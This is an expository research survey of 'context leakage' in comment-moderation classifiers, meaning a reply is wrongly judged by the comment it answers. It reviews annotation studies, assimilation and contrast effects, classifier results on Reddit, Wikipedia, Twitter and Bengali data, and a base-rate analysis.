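# Context leakage in comment moderation: when a classifier blames a comment for the text around it

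## What it means to judge a comment in its context

Comment moderation means deciding which comments may stay up on a forum, a news site or a social network. People cannot read them all. *CST* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that volunteer moderators on Reddit alone worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. Sites therefore use classifiers, programs that take a comment and return either a verdict, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", or a score that a threshold turns into a verdict. Developers trained the older classifiers only for this task. Many newer ones are large language models (LLMs), the general-purpose text models behind chatbots, which work from a written instruction. Either kind may also receive text from around the comment, such as the post, the comment above it or the whole thread.

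A classifier often needs the surrounding text to tell what a comment means. Wang and colleagues give the example of the reply "I agree," which supports excluding someone from a group if it answers a call to do so, but opposes the exclusion if it answers a person who objects.

Suppose one user calls another an idiot, and the second replies, "Please keep this about the article." A classifier that receives only the reply lets it pass, but when it also receives the insult, it flags the reply. This error is context leakage, because the reply is civil and the only abusive words came from the other user.

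The *target* is the one comment that the classifier has to judge, never the victim of abuse. The *context* is any other text that the classifier receives. The *parent* is the comment that the target directly replies to.

### Two uses of context

A classifier judging a comment may use the context to work out what the comment says, but not to mark it down for what another person said.

Both uses appear in the Reddit comments that Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) collected for *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*. Two separate groups of crowd workers, only one of which saw the parent, labeled each reply as hate, counter-hate (speech that opposes hate) or neutral. The reply "A brick is more effective." looks neutral alone but becomes hate once the reader knows that the parent proposed hitting a woman in the face with a chair. "You're a sick person." changes from hate to counter-hate because it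 rebukes a crude sexual taunt. In each case the parent supplies a missing part of the reply's own content, and a moderator who ignored it would misread the commenter.

The forbidden use of context probably explains one of the errors that Yu and colleagues list. A parent comment curses a woman "and her cronies", and the reply is "I have lost all respect for her." The human label is neutral because the reply expresses an attitude without vilifying anyone. The team's best network, which received both comments, predicted hate. The researchers suggest that this was "probably" because the network had picked up the reply's agreement with the parent. That is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require putting the same reply under a mild parent comment and seeing whether the flag disappears. LLMs have since overtaken this type of network, so the example illustrates the error but doesn't show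 how common it is today.

The missing test points to a definition. Write *t* for the target and *c* for the context. Let *f*(*t*, *c*) be the classifier's verdict and *y*(*t*, *c*) the correct label, meaning the one that a careful reader would give to *t* under the forum's rules, knowing *c*. Then compare one target under two contexts, *c* and *c*′:

- Context leakage: *f*(*t*, *c*) ≠ *f*(*t*, *c*′), although *y*(*t*, *c*) = *y*(*t*, *c*′).
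- Context neglect: *f*(*t*, *c*) = *f*(*t*, *c*′), although *y*(*t*, *c*) ≠ *y*(*t*, *c*′).

When there are only two labels, either failure means that exactly one verdict of the pair is wrong. But a wrong verdict alone doesn't prove either failure. A classifier that flags "Please keep this about the article." under every parent is wrong each time, but it does not leak. A change in verdict must also come from the context and not from chance, because an LLM can give different answers to the same input on different days. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) had Claude Haiku label a sample of about 60,000 comments a second time, and 2.4% of its flags changed even though the text was the same.

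This definition adapts an older requirement from machine learning called *counterfactual invariance*. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formally defines it as the requirement that a prediction stay the same when an irrelevant feature of the input changes. Moderation can't apply this requirement to every comment, because context is irrelevant to some targets but determines the correct label of others. A classifier that never receives any context meets the requirement perfectly, but gets one of the two "I agree." threads wrong. The requirement makes sense only for a *context-invariant item*, a target whose correct label is the same under every context in the test. For a *context-dependent item*, whose correct label changes with the context, the verdict should change too. A test should include both kinds of item, because a bad classifier can look perfect on a test with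 only one.

The correct label also depends on the forum's rules. A forum that bans endorsing an exclusion should remove "I agree." in one thread and keep it in the other. On a forum that bans only insults, the reply is harmless in both threads, so removing it from one would be leakage. Yu and colleagues defined hate as an attack meant to vilify, humiliate or incite hatred, which did not include merely agreeing with an abusive parent comment. Under a stricter rule, the network's verdict on "I have lost all respect for her." might have been right. Whoever builds the classifier has to settle the rules before anyone can count leaks.

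The word "leakage" has two better-known meanings, both unrelated to the one used here. Security researchers use it for the exposure of private data. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), for example, studies how an attacker can infer a secret in a model's context from outputs that look harmless. Engineers also use it for test examples that end up in a model's training data. The meaning here is closer to the "semantic leakage" that Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) describe in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, where irrelevant details in a prompt influence the text a model writes. *Guilt by Association* (2026) reports that this happens even when the detail is about a different person. One of its prompts is "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is...", and the mention of koalas can affect the answer about Michael. Those experiments test what a model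 writes, not how it judges comments, but the mistake is similar to blaming one commenter for another's insult.

### Assimilation and contrast

Leakage can move a verdict towards the surrounding text or away from it. Psychologists call these effects assimilation and contrast. *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments* (Sherif, Taub and Hovland, 1958) describes an experiment in which six students lifted weights of 55 to 141 grams and rated the heaviness of each from 1 to 6. In later sessions they first lifted an "anchor" weight, which the experimenter told them to call a 6. With an anchor of 141 grams, equal to the heaviest weight in the series, the ratings shifted up towards the anchor (assimilation). With much heavier anchors, up to 347 grams, the ratings shifted down, away from the anchor (contrast).

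Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, explain why the same information can shift a judgment toward it (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). People judge a thing by comparing their idea of it with a standard. Information produces assimilation when it becomes part of the idea and contrast when it becomes part of the standard. In their example, thinking of a politician disgraced by scandal, such as Richard Nixon, lowers people's trust in politicians in general, since he is one of them. But it raises their trust in Bill Clinton, a different person who looks honest by comparison. An experiment with German politicians supported this.

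Carried over to moderation, assimilation is leakage that pulls the verdict on the target towards the context, as when a classifier flags a civil reply to an abusive comment. Contrast is leakage that pushes the verdict away from the context, as when an abusive reply passes because the comment above it is worse. Which error results depends on the target as well:

| Context | Target | Assimilation risks | Contrast risks |
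|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Harmless | A wrong flag | No error |
| Abusive | Abusive | No error | Missed abuse |
| Civil | Harmless | No error | A wrong flag |
| Civil | Abusive | Missed abuse | No error |

The wrong flag in the third row is the least obvious. A dry remark that would pass unnoticed in a rough thread may look rude in a very polite one.

Schwarz and Bless call the two terms "catch-all" concepts, which give the direction of an effect and leave its cause open. The terms can therefore describe software without implying that it has a mind. Others have already applied them to text. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed people sentences with the words shaded by importance and asked them to rate single words. With randomly assigned shading, importance "leaks" into a word from its left-hand neighbour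 when the two form a phrase, like "New York", while unrelated neighbours produce contrast. *AMEL* (2026) applies both terms to LLM judgments, and Yue and Vance found contrast in LLMs that labelled toxic replies to toxic comments.

The surrounding text may shift verdicts in different directions for different models. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), LLM judges rated the same answer with and without other agents' messages in view, and the messages raised some judges' ratings and lowered others'. The average effect over several models or many threads can therefore be near zero even when individual verdicts shift in both directions.

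### The basic error measures

The *gold label* of a comment is the human label treated as correct when scoring a classifier. It is an imperfect stand-in for *y*. In the news comments that Yue and Vance used, a comment is labelled toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic. Meta acknowledges that its labellers sometimes make mistakes, and it may have two people review a sample and a third break any tie.

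A classifier's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless comments, by gold label, that it flags, and its *false-negative rate* is the share of harmful comments that it misses. Muminovic and Kadric Muminovic (2025), in *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages*, had four LLMs label 4,500 comments on YouTube and TikTok videos, first alone and then with a short description of the video. Without the description, GPT-4.1 flagged 86 of the 2,200 harmless comments, a false-positive rate of 3.9%, and missed 962 of the 2,300 toxic ones, a false-negative rate of 42%. With the description, the rates were 4.8% and 31%. The other three models also missed fewer toxic comments and flagged more harmless ones. Some of the new false positives may be leakage, but we can't tell from the totals, which don't show which comments changed verdict or why.

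*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two researchers labelled the Balkan comments themselves and agreed on 94% of them, with a kappa of 0.87. About half of those comments were toxic, so chance agreement was about 50%. Only 7.6% of the news comments in Yue and Vance were toxic. Two labellers who each flagged that share at random would agree on 86% of comments, so 94% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.57. Kappa also pools all comments, so it cannot show whether errors are concentrated in replies to abusive comments.

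A *risk ratio* is the probability of an outcome in one group divided by its probability in another. Replies to toxic comments are 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to harmless ones, a risk ratio of 2.39, according to Yue and Vance's gold labels. Their raters saw each comment without its parent, so the parent's tone cannot have influenced how they judged the reply.

That figure supports a serious objection to the ban on scoring a target by its context. If toxic parents attract toxic replies, the parent is evidence, and a classifier that is unsure about a reply could make fewer mistakes overall by using it. A site that wants to know which threads its moderators should open first has good reason to count the parent. But a verdict on a single comment holds the writer responsible for the words. Counting the parent there would wrongly flag some people who answered abuse politely, even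 though the parent's tone does not change what they wrote.

### Who runs these classifiers and what the errors cost

Platforms are the most visible users. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* describe the first deployments of more advanced AI systems for enforcing its content rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Roughly one removal in ten was therefore a mistake, though Meta wrongly removed fewer than one in a thousand of all items posted. These figures cover mistakes of every kind, so they don't measure the rate of leakage.

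For the commenter, a false positive means a penalty for something they did not do. Meta's *False Positive Volume* lists lost trust and frustration as the results. Assimilation concentrates these penalties on people who reply to abuse, including those who try to calm a thread or defend someone, so the forum loses the replies it most needs. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) deals with a related problem these people already face, in which classifiers flag them for quoting hateful words in order to oppose them. In those cases the hateful words are at least in the comment being judged, but leakage can get people flagged when they quoted nothing.

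False negatives leave abuse where its target and everyone else in the thread can read it. A site can reduce false negatives by accepting more false positives, or the reverse. After Meta cut back its proactive enforcement in 2025, it reported far fewer moderation mistakes, while Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* described the accompanying increase in harmful content. Unlike a badly placed threshold, leakage can't be fixed by moving the threshold. A stricter threshold catches more of the abuse that contrast hides, but it also flags more of the civil replies whose scores assimilation has raised.

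Chatbot operators run *guard models*, classifiers that screen users' requests and the chatbot's replies. When a guard model judges a reply, the context is usually the request. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) describes a guard model that flags replies because the request was harmful. As a result, the chatbot withholds a proper refusal or safe advice.

Researchers use classifiers to label collections of conversations. Many relied on Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, which closes at the end of 2026, and Yue and Vance expect LLMs to replace it. Researchers can mistake a classifier's errors for findings, though no commenter loses a post because of them. Assimilation will make toxic comments seem to prompt more toxic replies than they do, and contrast will make them seem to prompt fewer.

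## Choosing the context and labelling with it

Anyone who builds a moderation classifier has to decide how much of a thread to show the annotators who produce the gold labels and how much to show the classifier. If the two are given different context, the test scores can be misleading even when the annotators work carefully.

### What annotators change when they see the parent

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment they were judging, while the other also saw the parent comment and the discussion's title. Three workers in each group judged each comment, and the two groups' labels differed on 13 comments (5.2%). With context, nine of these changed from harmless to toxic and four from toxic to harmless, so the share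 labelled toxic rose from 4.4% to 6.4%.

In one published example, an editor asked, "But what if the user is a lesbian? Then what?" The reply, "Pigs Are People Too", followed by a pun, looked harmless on its own but toxic when read after the question. In the other, a reply asks, "Flaming gays? Or Burn a gay?" Workers called it toxic when they saw it alone, but not when they saw the parent comment, which was about a flame drawn on top of a gay pride emblem.

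In 2021, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli asked crowd workers to label about 8,000 tweets, first without context and then, three months later, with one to five preceding tweets. The share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10% with context, according to *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025). *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) counts 1,070 changed labels, 81% of them from toxic to harmless. Many of these tweets contain swearing that isn't aimed at anyone in the conversation, such as a basketball fan cursing a rival team.

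*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) introduced a larger collection, Civil Comments in Context (CCC). The team drew 10,000 random comments from Civil Comments, a public set of about two million. Ten raters had already judged each comment without its parent, and the team paid five new raters to judge it with the parent in view. A comment's toxicity score is the share of raters who called it toxic. The score stayed the same for 66.1% of comments, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. With scores converted to yes-or-no labels, only 5.3% of comments changed label.

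In one CCC reply, the commenter asks whether the other writer is revealing "innate bigotry and racism". 70% of raters who saw the reply alone called it toxic, but none did when the parent comment was shown. The parent comment accuses a group of wrecking its own country's environment and coming to do the same here.

The Reddit comments that Yu and colleagues collected changed far more often: 38.3% of the labels differed between the two groups of workers. The researchers had searched for hate words to find their 6,846 pairs of comments, and they used three labels instead of two, so there was more to change. Counterspeech suffered most when the parent was hidden. Of the replies that workers labelled counter-hate with the parent in view, 55% looked neutral to the other group and 19% looked like hate. (The paper's text reads this table the other way round, but its rows add up to 100% only in this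 direction.)

### Why the totals move in opposite directions

Xenos and colleagues describe the fall in CCC as consistent with the Wikipedia study, but that study found a rise.

Part of the difference between Wikipedia and Twitter arises because only comments that look toxic alone can become harmless in context, and their share was four times as large among the tweets. On Wikipedia, 4 of the 11 toxic-looking comments became harmless, and 9 of the other 239 (about 4%) became toxic. The totals for the tweets imply that roughly 60% of the toxic-looking ones became harmless and about 3% of the rest became toxic. If Wikipedia's rates held in a collection where 18% of comments look toxic alone, context would lower the toxic share there too. Eleven comments are too few for a reliable rate, but the calculation shows that whether context raises or lowers the toxic share depends heavily on how many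 comments look toxic alone.

A difference in the number of raters can also change scores. Suppose that every rater has a 5% chance of calling any comment toxic, with or without the parent. With ten raters who don't see the parent and five who do, as in CCC, the score would fall for about 31% of comments and rise for about 21%, even though context had no effect. CCC's real figures are more lopsided than the difference in rater numbers can produce by itself. But its two sets of raters were different people, so the rest of the fall could come from a more lenient second group rather than from the parent.

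The other studies also have weaknesses. The Wikipedia groups had only 23 and 19 members, and 13 tosses of a fair coin split nine to four or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in a larger sample, where workers called 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 1.5% of 10,000 other comments toxic with it. The tweet study avoided differences between groups by using the same group of annotators twice, but it always showed them the tweets without context first. A better design would recruit one pool of annotators and randomly assign each to see the parent comment or not. It would also have a second group label the comments without the parent, to show how many labels change by chance.

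Context can mislead human raters too. For *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, one of the three researchers read all 1,070 tweets whose labels changed when annotators saw the context. In 55% of them, the context was needed to judge the tweet. In 21%, the annotators had been wrong the first time, and 14% were unclear either way. In the remaining 10%, the annotators went wrong after seeing the context, which may have misled them. For example, they labelled "He's a disgusting excuse for a human" toxic on its own but harmless below tweets about a president and sexual assault. These are one researcher's judgments, but they suggest that labels made in context contain some leakage.

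How a labelling page presents the context may add to this contrast effect. Pavlopoulos and colleagues noticed in early trials that workers who saw more of the thread tended to ignore it, so they also asked whether the parent comment was less, more or equally toxic. That question makes workers read the parent, but it also asks them to make the comparison that produces contrast. Yu and colleagues instead showed the parent first and revealed the target after a delay of up to a few seconds. This encourages workers to read the parent without asking them to compare the two comments, so it is the safer choice.

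### When the annotators saw less than the classifier

Many collections have labels from people who never saw the parent. A classifier that does see it then loses points for using it correctly.

Scoring against labels made without context can heavily penalize a classifier that uses context. On the Wikipedia comments, a classifier that reproduced every label of the workers who saw the parent would flag 16 comments. Only 7 of those flags would match the labels made without context, and the classifier would appear to miss 4 of 11 toxic comments. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, would be 44%, and its *recall*, the share of toxic comments that it catches, would be 64%. A classifier that ignored the parent and copied the labels made without context would get 100% on both. The problem is hard to see in overall accuracy, because the first classifier would still agree with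 94.8% of the labels, most of which are "not toxic". On Yu and colleagues' Reddit comments, even accuracy would drop to about 62%.

Labels made without context are still useful for context-invariant items, because they can't contain leakage from a parent the annotators didn't see. They are wrong for context-dependent items, and an unsorted collection contains both kinds.

A similar problem arises when software supplies the labels. *Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) tested four types of classifier on 153,144 replies to tweets. The labels came from Perspective, the toxicity-scoring service, and a manual check found reasonable agreement. A classifier can do well on such labels by reproducing Perspective's output, whether or not it interprets the exchange correctly.

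The researchers' table doesn't show that the parent's words help, although they conclude that context brings substantial improvements. With the reply's text alone, the four classifiers had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.84. *F1* combines precision and recall, and reaches 1 only when both are perfect. When they also received the parent's text, three classifiers did worse and the fourth stayed at 0.70. The best score, 0.91, came from a classifier that used no text, only statistics such as word counts and sentiment scores. Some of those statistics describe the reply, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of context from the benefit of better information about the reply.

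A classifier can learn leakage from its training data. Anuchitanukul and colleagues had few examples in which context mattered, so they made more with a text generator. In one method, they took a harmless tweet, generated a toxic context for it, and labelled the pair toxic. They acknowledged that some labels would be wrong. A tweet such as "they were great for me" does not become abusive because somebody swore earlier, so many of these 5,000 examples probably taught the classifier assimilation. The classifier's F1 still rose, from 0.413 to 0.425 on the full test and from 0.220 to 0.264 on tweets whose human labels had changed in context, so a builder who checked only those scores would have kept the method.

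### Early classifiers gained little from the parent

Pavlopoulos and colleagues also trained and tested classifiers on their larger Wikipedia sample. They measured *ROC AUC*, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one; guessing gives 50%. BERT, a language model many researchers used at the time, scored 73.5% on the target both with and without the parent. Perspective's score rose from 79.3% to 81.9% when the team pasted the parent in front of the target, but the rise was not statistically significant. Each test contained only about 30 toxic comments, too few to reveal a modest gain.

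On other collections, joining the context and target into one text made classification worse. Anuchitanukul and colleagues compared a BERT classifier that saw only the target with one that received target and context as a single text. The second classifier had a lower F1 on seven of eight test sets, including one set of Reddit threads where it scored 0.67 and the target-only classifier scored 0.80. The researchers attribute this to the network's length limit, which often cut the combined text short. Versions that processed the context separately mostly matched the classifier without context.

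One of those versions seemed to do much better on abusive Reddit comments that annotators said needed context, with an F1 of 0.68 compared with 0.56 without context. But every comment in that set is abusive, so a classifier that flags more comments of every kind would also improve there, because the set has no harmless comments to flag by mistake.

Xenos and colleagues ran Perspective on CCC with and without the parent comment and compared its scores with those of the raters who saw the parent. Over all comments, adding the parent made no visible difference. It reduced the error only among comments whose human score differed by at least 0.2 between raters who saw the parent and raters who didn't. Even there the error stayed high, and it grew with the size of the difference. The researchers attribute this to Perspective's training on labels that people gave without context.

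The gain may only reflect lower scores. Most of the comments whose score changed looked milder in context, so anything that lowers Perspective's scores would reduce the error. A mild parent might lower them just by diluting a harsh reply. Xenos and colleagues tried artificial parents, long and short, toxic and harmless, and report that the error again grew with context sensitivity, but that doesn't show whether dilution explains the gain. Comparing the real parent with an unrelated, equally mild one would be a better test.

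Yu and colleagues provide better evidence that a classifier can benefit from context. They trained RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on labels from workers who had seen the parent. Adding the parent to the input raised its average F1 from 0.58 to 0.61, and its F1 on counter-hate from 0.38 to 0.44. When the classifier also had extra training data, adding the parent raised the average from 0.61 to 0.64. The paper's significance test compares the best classifier, which had both the parent and the extra data, with one that had neither, so it doesn't isolate the parent's contribution. Still, adding the parent produced about the same gain in every pair of versions, on a collection where context often changes the label.

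### Results from 2025 and 2026

Nouri and colleagues asked whether treating a thread as one long text caused the problem. They used the Contextual Abuse Dataset, about 25,000 Reddit comments that trained annotators labelled after reading the preceding thread. Their classifier represents the thread as a graph, with comments as points and replies as links. At each processing step, a comment's representation takes in information from the comments linked to it, so after three steps it includes information from comments up to three links away.

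Averaged over ten runs, F1 was 0.745 without context, 0.742 with the thread as one text, and 0.762 with the graph. The graph classifier caught 74% of the abusive comments that needed context, compared with 71% for the classifier without context, and did slightly better on the abusive comments that didn't need it. Wrong flags also lower F1, so extra flagging alone is unlikely to explain the result.

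Their main example is less clear. The target, "No u", is labelled abusive, and a homophobic insult stands three comments further up. Classifiers that could reach only one or two comments away did not flag "No u", while those that could reach three did. The researchers see this as correct use of context, and it is if "No u" turns the insult back on somebody. But a classifier that reacts to any slur within reach would also flag it. Replacing "No u" with a polite reply while keeping the insult would test for this.

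In *HICC* (2025), Schmid, von Däniken and colleagues tested three LLMs on German posts from X, many of which look harmless when read alone. Thirteen trained students browsed political and news discussions, read the surrounding conversation, and marked comments that called for a response. GPT-4o-mini, Grok-3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku then judged 1,674 hateful or toxic comments with and without the thread. All three are small models, and better ones have since come out.

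Overall recall rose by 1 to 3 percentage points, from 88–89% to 90–93%. The gain was much larger among the 102 comments that ordinary moderation tools had scored as least harmful: 15 points for GPT-4o-mini, 19 for Grok-3-mini and 16 for Claude 3 Haiku. For example, the annotators read the question "A green study?" as a sneer at the Green party, and all three LLMs flagged it only when they saw the thread.

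These figures cannot separate understanding from leakage, because the collection has almost no reliably harmless comments. An LLM that simply flagged more comments in any heated thread would also gain recall. Even the explanation for "A green study?" depends partly on another person's words. Schmid and colleagues say the sarcasm becomes clear especially after an earlier reply calls the Greens "brainless". GPT-4o-mini also over-flagged without context on a different German collection, where it caught every toxic comment but only 8% of its toxicity flags were correct.

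The best-controlled comparison uses *BenCoDiC* (Hoque, Nath and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 50,250 Bengali texts from the discussions under 100 political news videos on YouTube. Annotators saw the conversation and labelled about 60% of the texts as bullying. The team trained six language networks twice, once on the target text alone and once with the video's caption in front of it, along with the parent comment if the target was a reply. Targets, labels and training settings stayed the same, and no video appeared in both training and test data.

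Context raised the macro-F1 of all six networks, the average of the F1 scores for bullying and harmless texts, by 0.48 to 0.84 percentage points. Each network had nine matched pairs of runs, and for each the 95% confidence interval for the gain excluded zero. In a separate test on replies only, the caption added 0.28 points, the parent comment 0.66, and both together 0.93.

So the benefit is real but small, and context introduced errors as well as correcting them. With context, the best network correctly flagged the one-word comment "fake" but wrongly flagged "false", which it had passed when it saw the comment alone. It also stopped flagging a call to bring "Awami terrorists" to justice, which the annotators count as bullying. Hoque and colleagues give examples of both kinds of change but no totals. The best network's accuracy rose by 0.9 points, which could mean that context corrected 1%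 of verdicts and made 0.1% wrong, or that it corrected 5% and made 4.1% wrong, a difference that matters a lot to people whose comments a site removes.

### Finding the comments that need context

If only about one comment in twenty changes its label, a random sample wastes most of the money spent on showing context to annotators. Xenos and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict which comments are sensitive to context. For each comment in CCC they computed

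δ = toxicity score without the parent − toxicity score with the parent

and trained several models to predict δ. A BERT model did best, with a ROC AUC of 80% at picking out comments whose score had clearly fallen. Adding the parent to its input brought no improvement. The researchers suggest that the target often shows by itself that something is missing, as "NO!!" does.

They then used the model to choose 250 comments from the two million in Civil Comments and compared them with 250 random ones. New raters judged both sets with the parent comment in view. The chosen set contained more context-sensitive comments, and its raters more often said the parent had helped.

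The method can miss comments that read as complete and harmless on their own, because nothing in their text shows that the parent matters. One example is "A brick is more effective.", a reply in Yu and colleagues' collection that endorses violence against a woman. The model also learns from δ, which includes chance differences between ten raters and five. The method is a good way to find more examples for labelling but a poor way to decide that a comment can safely go without context.

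### A procedure for choosing and labelling

The parent comment and the original post are a good starting point. The parent helped more than the caption in the Bengali replies, and annotators tend to ignore longer threads. Comments further up the reply chain are helpful to include when the target refers to something in them. Nouri and colleagues got their best result with comments up to three links away, although the differences between two and five links were not significant. Anything posted after the target should be left out, since the commenter could not have been responding to it.

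*Annotators should see the same context as the classifier.* If they see less, the classifier loses points for using context well. If they see more, such as a picture that a text classifier never receives, it loses points for missing information it didn't have. Annotators should see the parent comment before the target, and the task should not ask them which is worse.

Labelling a random sample both with and without context gives an estimate of how many comments are context-dependent. Annotators should come from one pool and be assigned at random to see the context or not. Repeating part of the no-context labelling measures how often labels differ by chance. The dataset also needs comments chosen for their likely sensitivity to context, with their scores reported separately because a chosen sample can't be used to estimate the rate on the site. These should include harmless replies to abusive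 parent comments, which are missing from collections such as HICC.

*Context can cause more errors than it fixes.* Suppose that 500 of 10,000 comments are context-dependent and that a classifier without context gets all 500 wrong. Adding context might correct half of them, which removes 250 errors. But if it also turns more than 250 of the other 9,500 verdicts (about 2.6%) from right to wrong, the classifier makes more errors overall. A site where few comments depend on context may do better to show the classifier only the target comment, or to include the parent only for selected comments. A site that wants to protect counterspeech will usually need the parent, since annotators who didn't see it missed about three quarters of the counter-hate in Yu and colleagues' collection.

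The builder should ask annotators two questions: what the target's own words do once the context has made their meaning clear, and whether the target agrees with the parent, quotes it, objects to it, retaliates against it or does none of these. Applying the forum's rules to the two answers gives a gold label. If the rules change, the builder can recompute the labels without paying for new annotations.

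Asking separate questions also keeps one answer from hiding the other. One Reddit user called women "extremely stupid", and another replied by suggesting that he might be an "a\*\*hole". Workers labelled the reply hate when they saw it alone and counter-hate when they saw the parent comment. Both labels are partly right, since the reply opposes hate and also contains an insult, but Yu and colleagues' scheme allowed only one.

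Four kinds of reply cause most of the difficulty, and a written rule should settle each before labelling starts:

| Kind of reply | Flag it when | Keep it when |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The forum bans endorsing abuse, and the reply clearly endorses the abusive part | The forum bans only insults, or the reply agrees with some other point |
| Quotation | The writer adopts the quoted words as an attack | The writer reports, questions or rejects them |
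| Counterspeech | It adds an attack of its own that the rules forbid | It criticises the comment, even harshly |
| Retaliation | Its own words break the rules | It only complains, refuses or asks the other person to stop |

Annotators most need an explicit rule for replies that agree with an abusive comment. Hoque and colleagues' guidelines count a reply of "Agree" to a bullying comment as bullying. Under that rule, their network correctly flagged the reply "Right" when it was given the parent comment.

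A forum may want to treat someone who retaliates against an insult more gently than someone who starts a fight. If annotators record the provocation separately, the forum can account for it when setting the penalty. If they instead label the retaliatory insult harmless, they build contrast into the gold labels, and the classifier learns that abuse is acceptable below worse abuse.

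## How the comment being answered changes the verdict on the reply

Even with good labels and well-chosen context, a classifier can still blame a reply for the comment above it. It may misread the exchange and attribute an insult to the wrong writer. Or it may read both comments correctly but have learned that people who answer abuse are often abusive themselves. In either case, an abusive parent comment would make the reply look worse, an effect called assimilation. Yet when LLMs labelled nearly a million replies to news comments, the parent comment mostly had the opposite effect.

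### Two writers in one sequence

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the sequence began with an instruction to rate only the reply, followed by the parent, the reply, and a request to answer with one letter, from A for "very toxic" to D for "not toxic". The headings and quotation marks that separated the two comments were also tokens. They give the model clues about who wrote what, but nothing in its design keeps the parent's words out of the calculation.

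As the model processes the sequence, it updates its representation of each token with information from earlier tokens, and it produces the verdict at the end. For the open models, which anyone can download and run, Yue and Vance took the probabilities of the four letters at that point and used the combined share of A and B as the toxicity score. Everything the model has worked out about who insulted whom must therefore be available at that point. If the model represents the insult there but not who wrote it, a polite reply gets a high score.

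Researchers call the task of matching each property to its owner *binding*. The koala prompt in *Guilt by Association*, where one man's tastes affect the answer about another, looks like a binding failure within two sentences. Binding is harder in threads because "you" in the parent comment often means the person who goes on to write the reply, while "you" in the reply means the parent's author.

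Older classifiers often compress both texts into a single summary. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) tried several ways of avoiding this. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google LLM from 2024, write a paragraph of background on each post, hoping it would expose veiled hate, and used this as context instead of a parent comment. An encoder, a type of network, turned each text into a list of 768 numbers and passed them to a small classifier. When they pasted the background after the tweet, the same 768 numbers had to represent both. The average tweet had 17 tokens and the average background 78, so the tweet made up only 18% of the combined text.

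They compared four ways of adding the background, on 21,480 tweets and on 10,995 memes that annotators had labelled as misogynous or not. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over ten runs:

| How the background entered | Tweets | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| No background | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Encoded separately from the post | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Pasted after the post | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Merged with the post inside the encoder | 0.71 | 0.83 |
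| Written into the post by the LLM | 0.71 | 0.83 |

The more thoroughly a method mixed the two texts, the worse it did. Most of the gaps are only a point or two, and the averages come without error margins, but the order is the same for tweets and memes, as one would expect if mixing causes errors. The last method also makes the classifier judge a text that nobody posted instead of the writer's own words, a problem the scores don't measure.

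Encoding the post and the background separately did not prevent leakage, though. The classifier that did this still made hundreds of errors that the classifier without background had avoided. Its encoder never mixed the two texts, so the errors must have arisen when the classifier combined their encodings.

### The base-rate shortcut

The *base rate* of toxicity in a group of comments is the share that are toxic. With the risk ratio of 2.39 from the news comments, if 7% of replies to civil comments are toxic, then 16.7% of replies to toxic comments are too. A classifier can lower its error rate by using both this difference and the reply's wording.

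The calculation is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a reply is toxic divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after reading the reply = odds before reading it × strength of the wording

The strength of the wording is how many times more often such wording occurs in toxic replies than in harmless ones. Take a curt, sarcastic reply with a strength of 6:

- Below a civil comment, the odds start at 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075. Multiplied by 6, they become 0.45, a probability of 31%.
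- Below a toxic comment, the odds start at 0.167 / 0.833 = 0.20. Multiplied by 6, they become 1.2, a probability of 55%.

At a threshold of 50%, the classifier passes the reply in one thread and flags it in the other because the comment it answers is different. The reply's wording and meaning are the same in both threads.

By the same formula, a reply to a civil comment needs wording with a strength of at least 13.3 to reach 50%, while a reply to a toxic comment needs only 5. The parent decides the verdict only when the strength falls between those two values. Wording with a strength of 100, for example, gives probabilities of 88% and 95%, so the classifier flags both replies. If a classifier interprets wording well, most replies will provide strong evidence one way or the other, and few will fall in the range where the parent matters. The parent will decide the verdict much more often if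 the classifier interprets wording badly.

A classifier learns this shortcut from labelled threads because it reduces errors on the training data. But multiplying the evidence from the parent comment by the evidence from the reply's wording assumes that harsh wording is equally strong evidence of abuse below any parent. Harsh replies to an abusive comment are often rebukes, so the classifier will overestimate the chance that a reply is abusive in threads where people defend each other.

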